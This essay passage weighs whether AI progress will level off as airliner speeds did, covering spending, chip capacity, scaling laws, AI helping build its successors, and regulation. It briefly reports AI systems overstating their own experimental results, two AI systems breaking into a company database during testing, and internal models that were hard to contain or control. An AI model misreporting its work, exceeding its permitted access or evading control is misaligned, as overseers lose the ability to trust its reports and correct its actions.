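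Investors could stop funding AI's growth sooner. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital than their operations bring in, so they need outside money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed a projection that the combined capital spending of five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. But AI has already gone well beyond the point at which Congress lost interest in the Moon, probably because AI has customers. Understanding AI finds that AI revenue has grown faster than investment, and analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027.

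If spending levels off, the growth of computing power will slow but not stop. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If spending grows about 1.7-fold a year, the remaining growth of roughly 1.4-fold must come from better value for money. With flat spending, new capacity would double about every two years instead of every nine months. That would be a sharp slowdown, but capacity would still be growing, whereas ordinary airliners haven't become any faster since 1958.

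This is the most solid part of the case for saturation. If large increases in spending are an important cause of AI's progress, advanced AI is more likely to arrive in a given year before about 2030 than in a given year soon after. Someone who thinks advanced AI needs twenty more years of growth at the present rate should expect to wait much longer than twenty years.

A plateau might also come too late to matter. Ordinary airliners stopped getting faster in 1958, but by then they were fast enough to put ocean liners out of business. AI could likewise level off after learning to do most skilled work.

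### Chips, text and training

The growth of computing capacity has already slowed once, from a surge in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's release and new capacity grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between two generations of chips. The largest data centres are still growing fast. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

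Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that if the total number of AI chips doubles every nine months, it will grow from about 20 million in August 2026 to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Much of that capacity is already under construction.

Some of the recent gains will be hard to repeat. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Much of this growth came from a new generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI calculates that one of the best of these chips can run eight times as many agents as its predecessor, though its output in a test with a real model was only about half the calculated figure. The next generation should bring a roughly 2.2-fold improvement.

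AI developers also got a large one-time boost from chip production and data that already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and companies could easily switch them to AI. Vast amounts of text were already in digital form. Second Thoughts expects some of these advantages to run out. Once developers have used the text already on the internet, they will have to find or make new data to train on.

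Training AI models has diminishing returns, as flying faster does. Developers measure a model's "loss", which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that ten times as much computation reduced loss by only about 11%. If nothing else improved, each further 11% reduction would take ten times as much computation as the one before.

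On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published several years of data on its models' loss, measured on its own code. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The evidence comes from one company and one kind of text, and a model that predicts code better isn't necessarily better at an engineer's whole job. Still, if training were already close to a ceiling, one would expect loss to fall more slowly.

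An acceleration in AI progress doesn't show that the limit is far away. Stine's speed curve was at its steepest in 1961, eight years before crewed vehicles stopped getting faster. An acceleration may mean that researchers have found a new S-curve, and the data so far can't show where it will level off.

### AI that helps to build its successors

The most important difference between AI and aircraft is that AI can write the software and run the experiments that go into the next AI system. Faster aircraft didn't help anyone design even faster ones.

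Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based this on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure may be inaccurate, but the increase over six months is large.

Even a large share of the work can produce a modest gain in speed. Suppose that AI does its share instantly and people do the rest as fast as before:

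overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work AI does)

If AI takes over 26% of the work in research, research goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. Most of the speedup comes when AI takes over the last tasks that still need people.

This may be why Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind credited an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. By late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect is recent, but the company has an interest in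 sounding up to date, and the October report was based on measurements.

AI systems also still struggle with the most creative part of the work. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

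Suppose that AI does eventually take over all the research. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the formula from Bloom and colleagues, research productivity is proportional to level^(−β), where the level is how far the technology has advanced. If AI supplies the researchers, and an AI system that is twice as good does twice as much research, then effort rises in proportion to the level:

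growth rate is proportional to level^(−β) × level = level^(1 − β)

If β is below 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is above 1, progress slows even though AI keeps adding researchers. In the 2020 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the whole US economy, the latter down slightly from 3.4 in the 2017 version. Every doubling of AI's level would make its growth rate about 1.7 times as high with the value for chips, but would cut it to slightly less than a quarter with the newer value for the economy.

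Nobody has a reliable estimate of β for AI research, and the formula leaves out the computing power that experiments need. A million automated researchers would still have to wait for chips if they all needed to train large models. Thorstad thinks AI research is unlikely to escape the general rule that good ideas become harder to find. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. But he is arguing against the claim that machines will become far more intelligent than any human, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times more. AI could help improve AI for a few years, then run into diminishing returns and level off well short of that, but still be able to do most skilled work.

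AI's role in its own development is a good reason to doubt that its progress will level off as airliner speeds did, though it is too early to assume a runaway acceleration. The evidence from late 2026 fits a moderate but growing speed-up.

### Danger, opposition and the law

Side effects helped end the rise in travel speed, and AI has side effects too. Satariano and colleagues report that two AI systems broke into a company's database in July 2026 while their developers were testing them. People living near data centres have protested about electricity prices, water and damage to the environment, and many candidates ran against data centres in November's elections. Those elections gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and Understanding AI reports that they are expected to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda in January.

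Opposition to data centres could slow AI more directly than the ban on supersonic flight over land slowed aviation, because a county that refuses permission for a data centre denies developers some of the computing power they need to make their product. Developers can build in another county or country, but they lose time, and electricity may cost more there.

The state laws that take effect in 2027 are much milder. New York's will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, which is about what the five largest spenders invest every 35 seconds. Illinois has a similar law that will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the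 Bar on Frontier AI*). Neither law limits how capable an AI system may be, but the incidents that companies have to report could lead to stricter laws.

The stronger limit on AI's growth may come from the companies themselves. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

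If AI systems become harder to control as they become more capable, greater capability will bring danger, much as supersonic speed brought the sonic boom. A government or a company could then decide that a more capable system isn't worth the risk, however much people would pay for it. AI's growth could level off this way before AI can do most skilled work. Several countries would probably have to take part, since a company that stops alone leaves the work to its competitors.

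A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it for its own research, so development doesn't have to stop. By contrast, a supersonic airliner that nobody was allowed to fly over land was of little use to Boeing. Anthropic itself pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company does lose the income from selling the model, and developers that already depend on outside investors can't do without that income for long.
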